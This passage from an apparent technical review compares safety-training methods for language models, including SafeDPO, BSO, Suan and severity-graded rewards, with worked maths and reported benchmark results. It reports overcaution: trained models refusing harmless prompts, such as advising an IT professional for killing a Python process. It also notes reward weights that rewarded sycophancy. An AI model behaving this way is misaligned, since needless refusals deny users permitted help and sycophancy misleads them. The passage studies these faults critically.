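In the rearranged data, C and D lose to the same two responses by the same margin. If the policy could set each response's probability separately, training would reduce both probabilities by the same factor. For example, if the reference model wrote the poisoning plan three times as often as the abusive messages, the trained policy would still do so, but it would write both much less often. A real network might lower one probability faster than the other, because what it learns from other prompts also affects these two responses,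 but no comparison in the data ranks the less harmful response above the other.

This matters for the unsafe responses that a trained policy still produces, though not at the exact optimum, where both probabilities are zero. If two policies each produce unsafe responses 3% of the time, the unsafe responses may be mostly insults from one policy and help with poisoning people from the other. Neither SafeDPO's loss nor a count of unsafe responses distinguishes these two policies.

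Dropping the pair is still better than keeping it. The helpfulness annotators ranked D above C, so the original pair would teach the policy to prefer the poisoning plan. The labels can't justify reversing the preference because they are the same for both responses.

If all the recorded responses to a prompt are unsafe, SafeDPO drops every pair and learns nothing from that prompt.

### SafeDPO against methods with a cost model

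The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on the dataset's responses, then trained that model with SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and several versions of DPO. For SACPO and P-SACPO, they used the published models. The Peking University group's public reward and cost models scored the models' responses, and GPT-4 judged them separately. On the helpfulness scale, the fine-tuned starting model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness pairs scores 10. The last column gives the share of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that GPT-5.1 judged each model to have refused fully or partly.

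| Method | Helpfulness | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0 | 45.5% | 53.0% | not tested |
| DPO, helpfulness pairs | 10.0 | 37.6% | 43.4% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness pairs | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% | 4.0% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe winner | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.4% |
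| P-SACPO | 3.9 | 85.5% | 94.1% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO was the safest by both measures and about as helpful as Safe RLHF, the only method in the table that trains against a cost model. Over three random seeds, SafeDPO's average cost was −6.2 (standard error 0.1) and Safe RLHF's was −2.7 (standard error 0.6). SafeDPO trained in 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took nearly 10 hours, including its reward and cost models. However, to fit Safe RLHF into memory, Kim and colleagues ran it with a smaller batch than its developers had used, which may have made it perform worse.

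The choice of judge affects the comparison. When the researchers switched to an older reward model, closely related to the one Safe RLHF trains against, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. They attribute this to Safe RLHF overfitting its own reward model. The safety result depended less on the judge. Even the matching older cost model rated 96% of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 91% of Safe RLHF's.

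Five human annotators found almost no difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. They judged two responses from each model to 100 test questions, and rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. With 200 responses per model, these differences are well within sampling error. The annotators were instructed to count a response that redirects a harmful request as unhelpful, which explains why they rated 86.8% of the starting model's responses helpful.

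GPT-5.1's ratings favoured SafeDPO more clearly. In direct comparisons, it rated SafeDPO's response more harmless than Safe RLHF's 57.9% of the time and less harmless 36.4% of the time. When both responses were safe, it rated SafeDPO's more helpful 59.7% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also tested MoCAN, a method that uses trained reward and cost models to set the multiplier before it trains the policy. MoCAN was safest with a multiplier of 2, when 49.8% of its responses were safe. That was the highest multiplier they tried, so a higher one might have done better.

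### The swap matters more than the margin

Comparing SafeDPO with the DPO model trained only on pairs with a safe winner isolates the effect of the swap, because the two learned from the same pairs except for the swapped ones. That DPO model was barely safer than the starting model, while SafeDPO was about as safe as Safe RLHF even without a margin. In the water-company example, keeping only pairs with a safe winner would leave just A over B, which contains no unsafe response whose probability training could lower.

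Adding a margin of 10 to the other DPO models helped some of them more than others:

| Training pairs | Safe, no margin | Safe, margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Only pairs with a safe winner | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| Harmlessness pairs | 76.8% | 93.9% |

The last row comes close to SafeDPO, which scored 97.2% in this experiment. Harmlessness annotators aren't allowed to rank an unsafe response above a safe one, so the two methods should train on the same mixed-safety pairs with the same margin. They differ only in how they treat the other pairs. SafeDPO drops pairs of unsafe responses and ranks pairs of safe ones by helpfulness, while the harmlessness version ranks both by harm. SafeDPO was also more helpful, at 4.9 compared with 3.4. This comparison is the closest to a test of whether training should keep pairs of unsafe responses, and SafeDPO was no less safe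 without them. But the methods also treat pairs of safe responses differently, and the experiment again measured the share of unsafe responses, not their severity.

### Why does SafeDPO refuse harmless prompts?

All of SafeDPO's responses to XSTest's harmful prompts were safe, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's, but SafeDPO refused harmless prompts almost four times as often. When asked how to kill a Python process, it advised the user to contact an IT professional. It also warned that crushing an empty soda can may be dangerous and suggested consulting an adult.

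Kim and colleagues attribute this caution to the strict constraint, which excludes every unsafe response, whereas a limit on the average allows a few. That explanation doesn't fit the formula for the best policy, which removes only unsafe responses. Instructions for killing a Python process are safe, so they keep their full share of the probability. The refusals must come from how the network generalises. The training prompts come mostly from efforts to provoke harmful answers, so "kill" probably appears far more often in dangerous questions than in technical ones. A strong push on every mixed-safety pair could then teach the network to avoid the word itself. Testing SafeDPO on XSTest with and without its margin would show how much of this the margin causes, but the reported XSTest result covers only one version.

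### BSO: deriving the margin

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic, added to the loss without being derived from the objective. They start from a softer version of the constraint, in which an unsafe response loses a fixed amount of reward, $M$ (their $C$). Let $s$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-M\,s(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

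As $M$ grows, the solution approaches SafeDPO's. Let $p$ be the probability that annotators find $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\cdot\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\cdot e^{-M(s_w-s_l)/\beta}.$$

The three factors are the reference model's ratio, a correction for helpfulness and a correction for safety. Rearranged, the equation says that two numbers should be equal for every pair:

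$$R_{\mathrm{data}}=\frac{1-p}{p},\qquad R_\theta=e^{-\left(u+M(s_w-s_l)\right)},$$

where $u$ is the same gap as before. Training then becomes a problem of density-ratio matching, in which a model learns a ratio of probabilities without learning each probability separately.

To measure the mismatch, BSO uses a Bregman divergence. The developer picks a strictly convex function $h$, draws its tangent at $R_\theta$, and measures how far $h$ lies above that tangent at $R_{\mathrm{data}}$. The distance is zero only when the two ratios are equal. The true $p$ is unknown, but Nguyen and colleagues show that it drops out, apart from a constant, when the average runs over the annotators' choices. This leaves the loss

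$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BSO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[h'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta-h(R_\theta)-h'\!\left(R_\theta^{-1}\right)\right].$$

Each choice of $h$ gives a different loss with the same best policy. A logistic choice gives the loss $-\log\sigma\big(u+M(s_w-s_l)\big)$. For a safe winner and an unsafe loser, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u-M)$, which is SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta=M$.

### Does the derivation justify the margin?

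The derivation holds for the original helpfulness pairs, but SafeDPO applies its margin after the swap. Responses A and D have rewards of 1 and 4, so about 5% of annotators would find A more helpful. With $M=10$ and the original comparisons, the loss is lowest when the gap $u$ in favour of A is $10-3=7$, the penalty minus D's advantage in helpfulness. A larger $M$ raises this target. After the swap, A is labelled as preferred in every comparison, and $-\log\sigma(u-M)$ keeps falling as $u$ grows, whatever the value of $M$. The margin then affects only how strongly training widens the gap, as Kim and colleagues say.

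BSO's practical version also swaps pairs and drops those with two unsafe responses, because a large $M$ made training numerically unstable. It keeps a moderate $M$ in the loss. The proof that BSO recovers the best policy for a given $M$ doesn't cover this version, so the margin in the BSO that Nguyen and colleagues trained has no more theoretical support than the one in SafeDPO.

One of Kim and colleagues' experiments, DPO on helpfulness pairs with a margin of 10, happens to test the derived loss without the swap, because it is exactly BSO's logistic loss with $M=10$. Only 51.6% of the trained model's responses were safe. The likely reason is that when a dataset records the unsafe response as more helpful than the safe one, the margin reduces the pair's weight to $\sigma(-10)$, or about 0.00005, so the pair is nearly ignored instead of reversed. The model then has to learn safety almost entirely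 from pairs in which annotators found the safe response more helpful, and these may be scarce on dangerous prompts. They would be enough if each pair were compared an unlimited number of times, but a fixed dataset usually has one comparison per pair.

Under the softer objective, binary labels give C and D the same penalty $M$, so their relative probability depends only on helpfulness and the reference model. With $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, the best policy produces the poisoning plan $e^{4-2}\approx 7.4$ times as often as the abusive messages, however large $M$ is. BSO drops the pair, so it doesn't learn this preference directly.

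### BSO's weights and results

The part of BSO that does differ from SafeDPO is the choice of $h$. Under the logistic choice, a pair's weight in the gradient is $R_\theta/(1+R_\theta)$, which never exceeds 1. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a function called scaled Basu's power divergence, with the weight

$$\frac{R_\theta^{1+\kappa}+R_\theta^{-\kappa}}{4},$$

where $\kappa$ (their $\lambda$) sets how strongly training emphasises mixed-safety pairs. At $R_\theta=1$, the value for a pair of safe responses at the start of training, the weight is 0.5, as in DPO. For a mixed-safety pair it has no upper limit.

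The BSO experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with the same public reward and cost models as judges. For both models, the charts show BSO ahead of Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on helpfulness and the share of safe responses. DeepSeek-V4, used as a second judge for the Llama model, also rated BSO ahead. The best settings for the Qwen model were $M=30$ and $\kappa=0.2$. Safety and helpfulness got worse when $M$ was 40 or higher, and both collapsed when $\kappa$ reached 0.6.

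With those best settings, the printed formula gives a mixed-safety pair a weight of about $10^{15}$ at the start of training. Training caps the size of each update, which keeps the network stable, but if a batch of 16 contains any mixed-safety pair, the pairs of safe responses contribute almost nothing to the update until the mixed pair's gap approaches 30. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that BSO emphasises safety without disturbing what the model learns from the other pairs. It may also help explain why slightly larger values of $\kappa$ were so damaging.

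The two papers also report different results for small margins. Kim and colleagues found high safety at every value from 0 to 20, while Nguyen and colleagues found that safety barely improved when $M$ was small. They used different losses and models that differ in size and prior training, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

### Suan: when the preferred response also becomes less likely

*Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) describes a problem with DPO losses in general, including SafeDPO. These losses depend only on the relative probability of two responses, so they can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. If the probability of the preferred response A halves and that of D falls to a hundredth of its starting value, the DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ falls from 0.693 to 0.517. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which may be worse than A. The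 paper links this effect, called likelihood displacement, to lower quality and needless refusals.

They also argue that proofs about the best policy matter little, because training rarely gets near it. They therefore choose the gradient first and work back to a loss. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the policy's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected response, and $q^+_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $q^-_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's. The loss is

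$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q^+}{q^-}+\tau\right)+\beta\left[\log\cosh\!\left(\frac12\log\frac{q^+}{q^+_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)+\log\cosh\!\left(\frac12\log\frac{q^-}{q^-_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)\right].$$

The first term uses the policy's probabilities instead of their change since the start of training, so a pair that the policy already orders correctly has little weight. The constant $\tau$, set to 1, has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's margin, so training eases off sooner. The second term pulls each response's probability back toward its value under the reference model, and the strength of this pull is at most $\beta/2$. If the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, this term raises its probability again.

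The same term also limits how far training can lower the probability of an unsafe response relative to a safe one. Suppose the unsafe response starts out $e^5\approx 148$ times as likely as the safe one, $\beta=0.1$, and the policy can set both probabilities freely. The two terms balance when the safe response is about 7 times as likely as the unsafe one, whereas SafeDPO would keep widening the ratio without limit. Suan therefore trains a preference for the safe response but does not push the unsafe one's probability to zero.

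Using whole-response probabilities is also a problem because long texts have much lower probabilities than short ones. A specific 300-word poisoning plan is far less likely than a specific one-sentence refusal, even if the model nearly always responds with some poisoning plan. The first term would count that pair as already correct and barely change the model.

### How strong is the evidence for Suan?

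Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned each of eight open base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-3-7B, on Alpaca's instruction data and then trained it on *PKU-SafeRLHF* preferences. In their charts, models trained with DPO and SafeDPO resisted harmful prompts well, but they refused more harmless prompts on XSTest and a second benchmark and wrote poorer answers to ordinary instructions. Suan came close to DPO's safety without these drawbacks. On Gemma-2, DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred responses much less likely, but Suan did not.

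These tests cover more models than the SafeDPO and BSO experiments, and they measure quality on ordinary requests. But the comparison favours Suan in two ways. The researchers tuned its settings on safety, refusals and helpfulness, but left the other methods at their published defaults. They also skipped SafeDPO's first step, fine-tuning the model on responses from the safety dataset. Without that step, the model assigns lower probability to the preferred responses, which could make displacement worse. Cherednichenko and Klypa doubt that the step remedies displacement, but they don't report a test of it.

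Suan's loss contains no safety labels, so its results don't show how best to use them. The loss keeps every pair, including those with two unsafe responses. The type of preference determines whether this preserves the order of C and D, since harmlessness pairs would favour the abusive messages and helpfulness pairs would favour the poisoning plan. The main text doesn't specify which type Suan used. Plain DPO's strong safety scores suggest harmlessness pairs, because DPO on helpfulness pairs made Kim and colleagues' model less safe.

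The XSTest results for SafeDPO confirm that excessive refusal is a problem, but they don't show that displacement causes it. All four methods that Kim and colleagues built on the DPO loss allow displacement, yet the models trained with them refused between 0% and 12.4% of the harmless prompts, so the choice of pairs and the strength of the push must matter as well.

BSO and Suan differ on that last point. BSO trains more strongly on mixed-safety pairs than SafeDPO does, while Suan weakens the training signal once a pair is ranked correctly. Their experiments don't show which approach is better, because Nguyen and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. BSO's advantage over SafeDPO could come with even more refusals of such prompts.

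## How can severity grades enter training, and do they help?

SafeDPO and BSO treat the abusive messages (C) and the poisoning plan (D) alike, because both are labelled "unsafe". Severity grades separate them, since C is minor and D is severe. A developer can use this difference to set the size of a penalty, the margin in a preference pair, the limits that the policy must meet, or the weight of each training example. The intended effect of each method is fairly easy to work out, but most of the relevant experiments changed several things at once, so it is harder to find evidence that the methods help.

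### A penalty for each grade

The simplest option is to give each grade $g$ a penalty $w_g$, with zero for "none", and subtract it from the reward. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-w_{g(x,y)}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

This is BSO's softened objective with one penalty per grade in place of the single penalty $M$. The solution has the usual form:

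$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y)-w_{g(x,y)}\big)\Big).$$

This example uses the same rewards as before (1 for the complaint procedure A, 0 for the refusal B, 2 for C and 4 for D), equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$. The table compares a flat penalty of 5 with a severity-weighted one.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D | All unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
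| 5 for any unsafe response | 65.7% | 24.2% | 1.2% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| 3 for minor, 7 for severe | 65.7% | 24.2% | 8.9% | 1.2% | 10.1% |

Both policies write an unsafe response 10.1% of the time. Most of these responses are insults under the graded penalty, but poisoning plans under the flat penalty, because the plan has the higher reward.

In reinforcement learning the policy keeps writing new responses, so the developer needs a model that predicts their grades. The natural cost is the expected penalty,

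$$C(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{grade}=k\mid x,y).$$

The ordinal model described earlier gave the abusive messages a 46% chance of being minor, 22% moderate and 5% severe. With penalties of 1, 10 and 100 for these grades, the expected penalty is 7.4, of which 4.7 comes from the 5% chance that the messages are severe. When penalties rise this steeply, the expected penalty depends mostly on how well the model can rule out severe harm, and classifiers are worse at assigning the right grade than at separating safe from unsafe.

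For training from a fixed dataset, the developer can put the same penalties into BSO's logistic loss. With $u$ again the gap in the DPO loss in favour of the more helpful response $y_w$, it becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(u+w_{g(x,y_w)}-w_{g(x,y_l)}\big).$$

Annotators find D more helpful than C, so D is $y_w$ and the penalties add 4 to $u$. If many annotators compared the two, about 88% would choose D, and the loss would be lowest at $u=-2$, which favours C. But with only one comparison per pair, the loss has the same weakness as its binary version. The penalties cut the pair's influence at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.02, but the pair still pushes the model towards D.

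### The grades don't supply the penalties

Grades establish only the order of the penalties, $w_{\text{minor}}<w_{\text{moderate}}<w_{\text{severe}}$. The developer chooses their values. Suppose one policy writes abusive messages in 10% of its responses, and another writes a poisoning plan in 1%. Their average penalties are $0.10\,w_{\text{minor}}$ and $0.01\,w_{\text{severe}}$. The second policy is better if the penalties are 3 and 7 (0.07 against 0.30), but the first is better if they are 1 and 100 (0.1 against 1). Which policy is better depends on how many abusive messages are as bad as one poisoning plan, which the annotators weren't asked to judge.

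The penalties also have to be in units of reward. A penalty of 7 is large if most rewards lie between 0 and 4 but negligible if they are in the hundreds. So the developer has to decide both how the levels of harm compare and how much helpfulness to give up to avoid each one.

A developer could estimate the numbers from someone's overall rankings of responses. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria, used 89 of them, and defined the reward as a weighted sum of the scores. They fitted the initial weights to rankings produced by language models, then changed some by hand. They had to make one change because the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks. In another experiment, they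 raised the weight on fulfilling requests, which made the trained models both more helpful and more harmful.

Gaebler and colleagues state that their method does not determine which priorities a model should have. Similarly, fitting severity penalties to rankings recovers the priorities of whoever did the ranking, and the developer still has to decide whether to adopt them.

### A margin that grows with the gap between grades

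Grades can also reorder pairs. The developer makes the less severe response the winner, whichever one annotators found more helpful, and requires it to win by a margin that depends on the two grades:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u-(w_{g(x,y_l)}-w_{g(x,y_w)})\big).$$

The idea comes from the score gaps Meta tried in Llama 2's reward model. Meta's annotators judged the size of each gap directly, whereas here the developer calculates it from two separate grades.

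With penalties of 3 and 7, the pairs that involve A, C and D have the following margins. The last two columns give each pair's weight in the gradient under the graded margin.

| Pair, winner first | SafeDPO's margin | Graded margin | Weight at $u=0$ | Weight at $u=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 10 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| A and D | 10 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| C and D | pair dropped | 4 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

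Unlike SafeDPO's constant margin, the graded margin nearly stops pushing on C once A leads it by 5, but keeps pushing on D. It also restores the pair of C and D, so training can favour the least severe response even when every recorded response to a prompt is unsafe. But favouring C over D can make C more common unless other pairs rank C below a safe response.

Because each margin is defined as the difference between two penalties, the margins add up. A margin of 3 for A over C and 4 for C over D gives 7 for A over D. A cost model can therefore satisfy all the margins at once, whereas margins chosen separately for each pair might contradict one another. The margin affects how far apart the costs end up in a cost model, but in DPO on reordered pairs, as in SafeDPO, it only affects how long each pair continues to influence training.

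### A separate limit for each level

A developer who finds it hard to put a price on harm can set a maximum frequency for each grade instead:

$$P(\text{minor})\le d_1,\qquad P(\text{moderate})\le d_2,\qquad P(\text{severe})\le d_3.$$

Each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier, and a response with grade $k$ receives a penalty of $\lambda_k$. The multipliers have the same function as the penalties $w_k$, but training determines their values.

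In the water-company example, suppose at most 5% of responses may be minor violations and at most 0.1% may be severe ones. The multipliers that achieve this are about 3.6 for minor violations and 9.5 for severe ones. A single limit of 5.1% on all unsafe responses allows the same total, but the best policy under it writes the poisoning plan 4.5% of the time, 45 times as often as under the separate limits.

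The limits still express a value judgement, but people can discuss it without knowing anything about the reward model. "No more than one severe response in a thousand" means the same thing however the rewards are scaled. The penalties that follow from the limits are less intuitive. Here the limit on minor harm is 50 times looser than the limit on severe harm, yet the severe penalty is less than three times the minor one, because each penalty enters through an exponential.

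The limits are safer to state cumulatively, as "minor or worse", "moderate or worse" and "severe". The penalty for a severe response then includes all three multipliers, while the penalty for a minor one includes only the first. Since multipliers are never negative, the total penalty can't fall as severity rises. With separate limits, a minor response may get a larger penalty than a severe one if the limit on minor harm is tight and the limit on severe harm is loose.

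Rare harms are hard to measure. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of severe responses is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 graded responses from the trained policy, none of them severe. During training, a batch of 1,000 responses from a policy exactly at the limit contains one severe response on average and often none, so updating $\lambda_3$ from counts would be very noisy. Predicted probabilities from a grading model reduce the noise, but they only help if the model is well calibrated for rare grades. The limits apply to averages over prompts, so they don't bound the harm on any particular prompt.

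### Weights on training examples

The last option leaves the objective alone and multiplies each example's loss by a weight $v_i$ that depends on its grade:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i v_i}.$$

The developer might give the pair "A over D" five times the weight of "A over C". Showing the network the first pair five times as often has much the same effect.

Example weights emphasise severe harm early in training, but the emphasis fades as the network learns to order the pair. A margin maintains the emphasis for longer. Once A leads D by 5, the ordinary DPO gradient for the pair is scaled by 0.007. An example weight of five raises this factor to 0.03, whereas the margin of 7 keeps it at 0.88. If the policy could set every probability separately, the weights wouldn't change the target for any pair. They matter because a network has to fit all the pairs with the same parameters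 and in limited time.

Weighting can also move a classifier's boundary. Suppose the classifier can't distinguish a kind of safe response from a kind of severely harmful one, and the two are equally common in the data. Without weights, it gives both a cost of 0. If severe examples count five times as much, both get a cost of $\log 5\approx 1.6$, which puts the safe responses on the unsafe side of the boundary. A developer may accept more false alarms to avoid missing severe harm, but the policy is then likely to refuse more harmless requests.

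The weights in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* have a different purpose, despite the name. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A judge model gave harm scores to the reasoning, the answer and the whole output. The researchers kept a pair only if the two whole-output scores differed by more than a threshold, then split the loss between the reasoning and the answer in proportion to each part's score difference:

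$$v_{\text{reasoning}}=\frac{d_{\text{reasoning}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}}+d_{\text{answer}}},\qquad v_{\text{answer}}=\frac{d_{\text{answer}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}}+d_{\text{answer}}}.$$

The two weights always sum to one, so a pair whose reasoning and answer each differ by four points has the same weights, one half each, as a pair where each differs by one point. The size of the harm determines whether a pair enters the dataset, but not how much it counts afterwards.

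Hu and colleagues found that their method did better than ordinary DPO on both safety and general ability when both were used to train Llama-3.1-8B on the same pairs. This supports directing the loss at the faulty part of an output, but it doesn't show that severe examples should count more, because all the pairs had already passed the threshold.

### What does a grade measure?

All four options depend on how the grades are defined. *PKU-SafeRLHF* grades the harmful event by its reach and the response it would require. Ji and colleagues define minor harm as short-term harm that affects individuals and needs no outside help to put right. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law, may hurt an individual badly or a group to a limited extent, and needs professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources.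 They based the scale partly on film ratings, emergency management and Anthropic's rules for scaling up its models.

OpenAI uses a different scale in its work on "safe-completions", a method of safety training that it applied to GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, combine how bad the harm could be with how likely it is:

| Grade | Definition |
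|---|---|
| Negligible | worst case is mild, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | worst case is moderate, but unlikely |
| Moderate | worst case is moderate, with a non-trivial likelihood |
| High | worst case is severe, or moderate or severe harm is likely |

The two scales can disagree about C and D. On the Peking University scale, D is severe because of what poisoning a reservoir would do to a city. On OpenAI's scale, D's grade depends largely on whether the plan would work. A plan too vague to carry out fits the definition of "negligible", because harm is extremely unlikely, and also that of "high", because the worst case is severe, so the grader has to choose. The user could send the abusive messages in C within a minute, so a grader who thought their worst case moderate would have to grade them "high". C would then rank above D if the grader had chosen "negligible" for D.

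Likelihood depends on details that vary between responses, such as quantities, materials and the order of steps, while reach depends more on what the user asked for. Language models wrote most of the *PKU-SafeRLHF* prompts at specified severity levels, so the dataset's grades plausibly vary more between prompts than between two unsafe responses to the same prompt. This is an inference from how the researchers built the dataset, but anyone with the data could check it by counting the pairs of unsafe responses whose grades differ.

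If the inference is right, the grades would seldom separate two responses like C and D in this dataset. Two severe responses to the same prompt have a margin of zero and receive the same penalty, so training does not favour the less harmful one. The grades would mainly give some prompts more influence on training than others, because a severe response to one prompt would be penalised more, relative to a safe response, than a minor response to another.

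### Safe-completions: graded training and less severe failures

OpenAI's work is the most relevant large-scale evidence, because both the training signal and the evaluation were graded. Older safety training rewarded a model for deciding correctly whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues instead score each response for helpfulness, $h$, and for compliance with the safety policy, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

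$$r=h\cdot s.$$

A fully compliant response has $s=1$, a severe or definite violation has $s=0$, and borderline or low-severity violations lie in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. The four-level scale above was used only in the evaluation, where a separate grading model applied it without seeing OpenAI's policy.

With invented scores, the water-company responses might receive these rewards:

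| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Graded reward | Reward if any violation scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complaint procedure | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: one-sentence refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C: abusive messages | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| D: poisoning plan | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy writes only C and D, the graded reward trains it toward C, while the binary reward does not. But the graded reward also ranks the abusive messages in C above a bare refusal, because a response with a minor violation can gain more for helpfulness than it loses for safety. And because the score combines how bad a violation is with how clear it is, C also scores zero, and loses its advantage over D, if the policy model classifies the messages as a definite violation.

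To test the method, the researchers gave one model refusal training and another safe-completion training, keeping the architecture, amount of safety training and other data the same. Each model responded four times to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A smaller share of the safe-completion model's unsafe responses had moderate or high harm, whether the user's intent was benign, unclear or malicious. Moderate or high harm was also less common among all its responses, so the difference doesn't just come from the model making more minor mistakes. Human reviewers of 2,000 prompts rated a third fewer of its responses clearly unsafe than of the refusal-trained model's.

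The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra failures were mostly low-severity. A reward in which helpfulness can offset minor violations would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that the reward caused it.

Differences between OpenAI's released models were larger. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses had moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for its predecessor o3. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison shows little about the reward's effect.

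Even the controlled experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because safe-completion training differs from refusal training in other ways that could make failures less severe. It also teaches the model to give partial answers, rewards constructive refusals, and evaluates the response instead of the request. A model that has learned to answer dangerous questions in general terms will leave out operational detail even when it misjudges what is safe to say, whether its reward is graded or binary. Repeating the training with $s$ rounded to 0 or 1 would separate the effect of grading from the effects of these other changes.

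### Severity in reward models and rubrics

In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) removed severity information from training and measured the difference. This information came from language models, not from human grades. Their reward model takes a written safety guideline as input along with the conversation, so developers can change the rules without retraining.

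To produce the severity data, the researchers had a language model divide each harm category into types, order the types by severity, and write guidelines that ban only the worst type, the worst two, and so on. They kept a pair of guidelines only if the stricter one reliably caught what the more lenient one caught. The reward model then had to rate the same response as safer under the lenient guideline. If $\ell$ is the model's log-odds that the response is safe, the loss is

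$$-\log\sigma\big(\ell_{\text{lenient}}-\ell_{\text{strict}}-m\big).$$

(The published formula swaps the two guidelines, presumably by misprint, since responses would then count as safer under stricter rules.) The margin $m$ is the same for every pair, so only the order of severity matters, not the size of the difference.

The table shows how often three versions of the model picked the safer option in a pair. The other augmentation in it adds and removes whole categories from the guidelines.

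| Training data | Guideline pairs from BeaverTails | Guideline pairs from WildGuardMix | Safe RLHF response pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither augmentation | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Severity augmentation | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| Both augmentations | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the severity data. The gains in the first two columns are unsurprising because the researchers made the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs. The last column is more interesting because it uses people's comparisons of real responses for harm. But the full model also trained on 83,000 Safe RLHF pairs. If the version without severity data trained on them too, the ten-point gain means that artificial severity pairs improve the ranking of real responses. If it did not, the gain may only reflect training on similar comparisons.

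Jiang and colleagues also credit the severity data with most of the improvement in calibration. Their figures support this on WildGuardMix but not on BeaverTails, where the calibration error fell from 0.056 to 0.049 with the severity data and to 0.017 after the other augmentation.

Policies trained with the full reward model did best on a combined score for safety and helpfulness. In all five reinforcement-learning settings, they were more helpful but less safe than policies trained with an ordinary Llama model as the judge. The experiments didn't include a reward model without severity data, so they don't show what that data contributed to the policies.

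Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used grades more directly in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They wanted to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer with very little data. A judge model graded each response to a harmful request from 1 (no real help) to 5 (complete help), and a grade of $g$ earned a reward of $(5-g)/4$. When the model showed its reasoning, the answer counted for three quarters of the reward and the reasoning for one quarter.

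The researchers chose severity grades over a yes-or-no judgement to strengthen the training signal. Their method, evolution strategies, makes random changes to the model's weights, tests 30 altered copies in each round, and moves the weights toward those of the copies that score best. They trained on only 15 harmful and 15 benign prompts, so a yes-or-no judgement would often give several copies the same score. Grades break these ties by separating copies whose responses differ in severity.

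Evolution strategies with a graded reward and an added pull toward the original weights lowered the share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%. With the same reward, evolution strategies without the pull reached 13.8%, and GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 15.2% using different training prompts. Neither of these two smaller improvements was distinguishable from zero, so the graded reward was not enough by itself. Its contribution to the successful run is unknown because there was no binary version for comparison. Each method was trained only once, and the same judge model graded both training and test responses.

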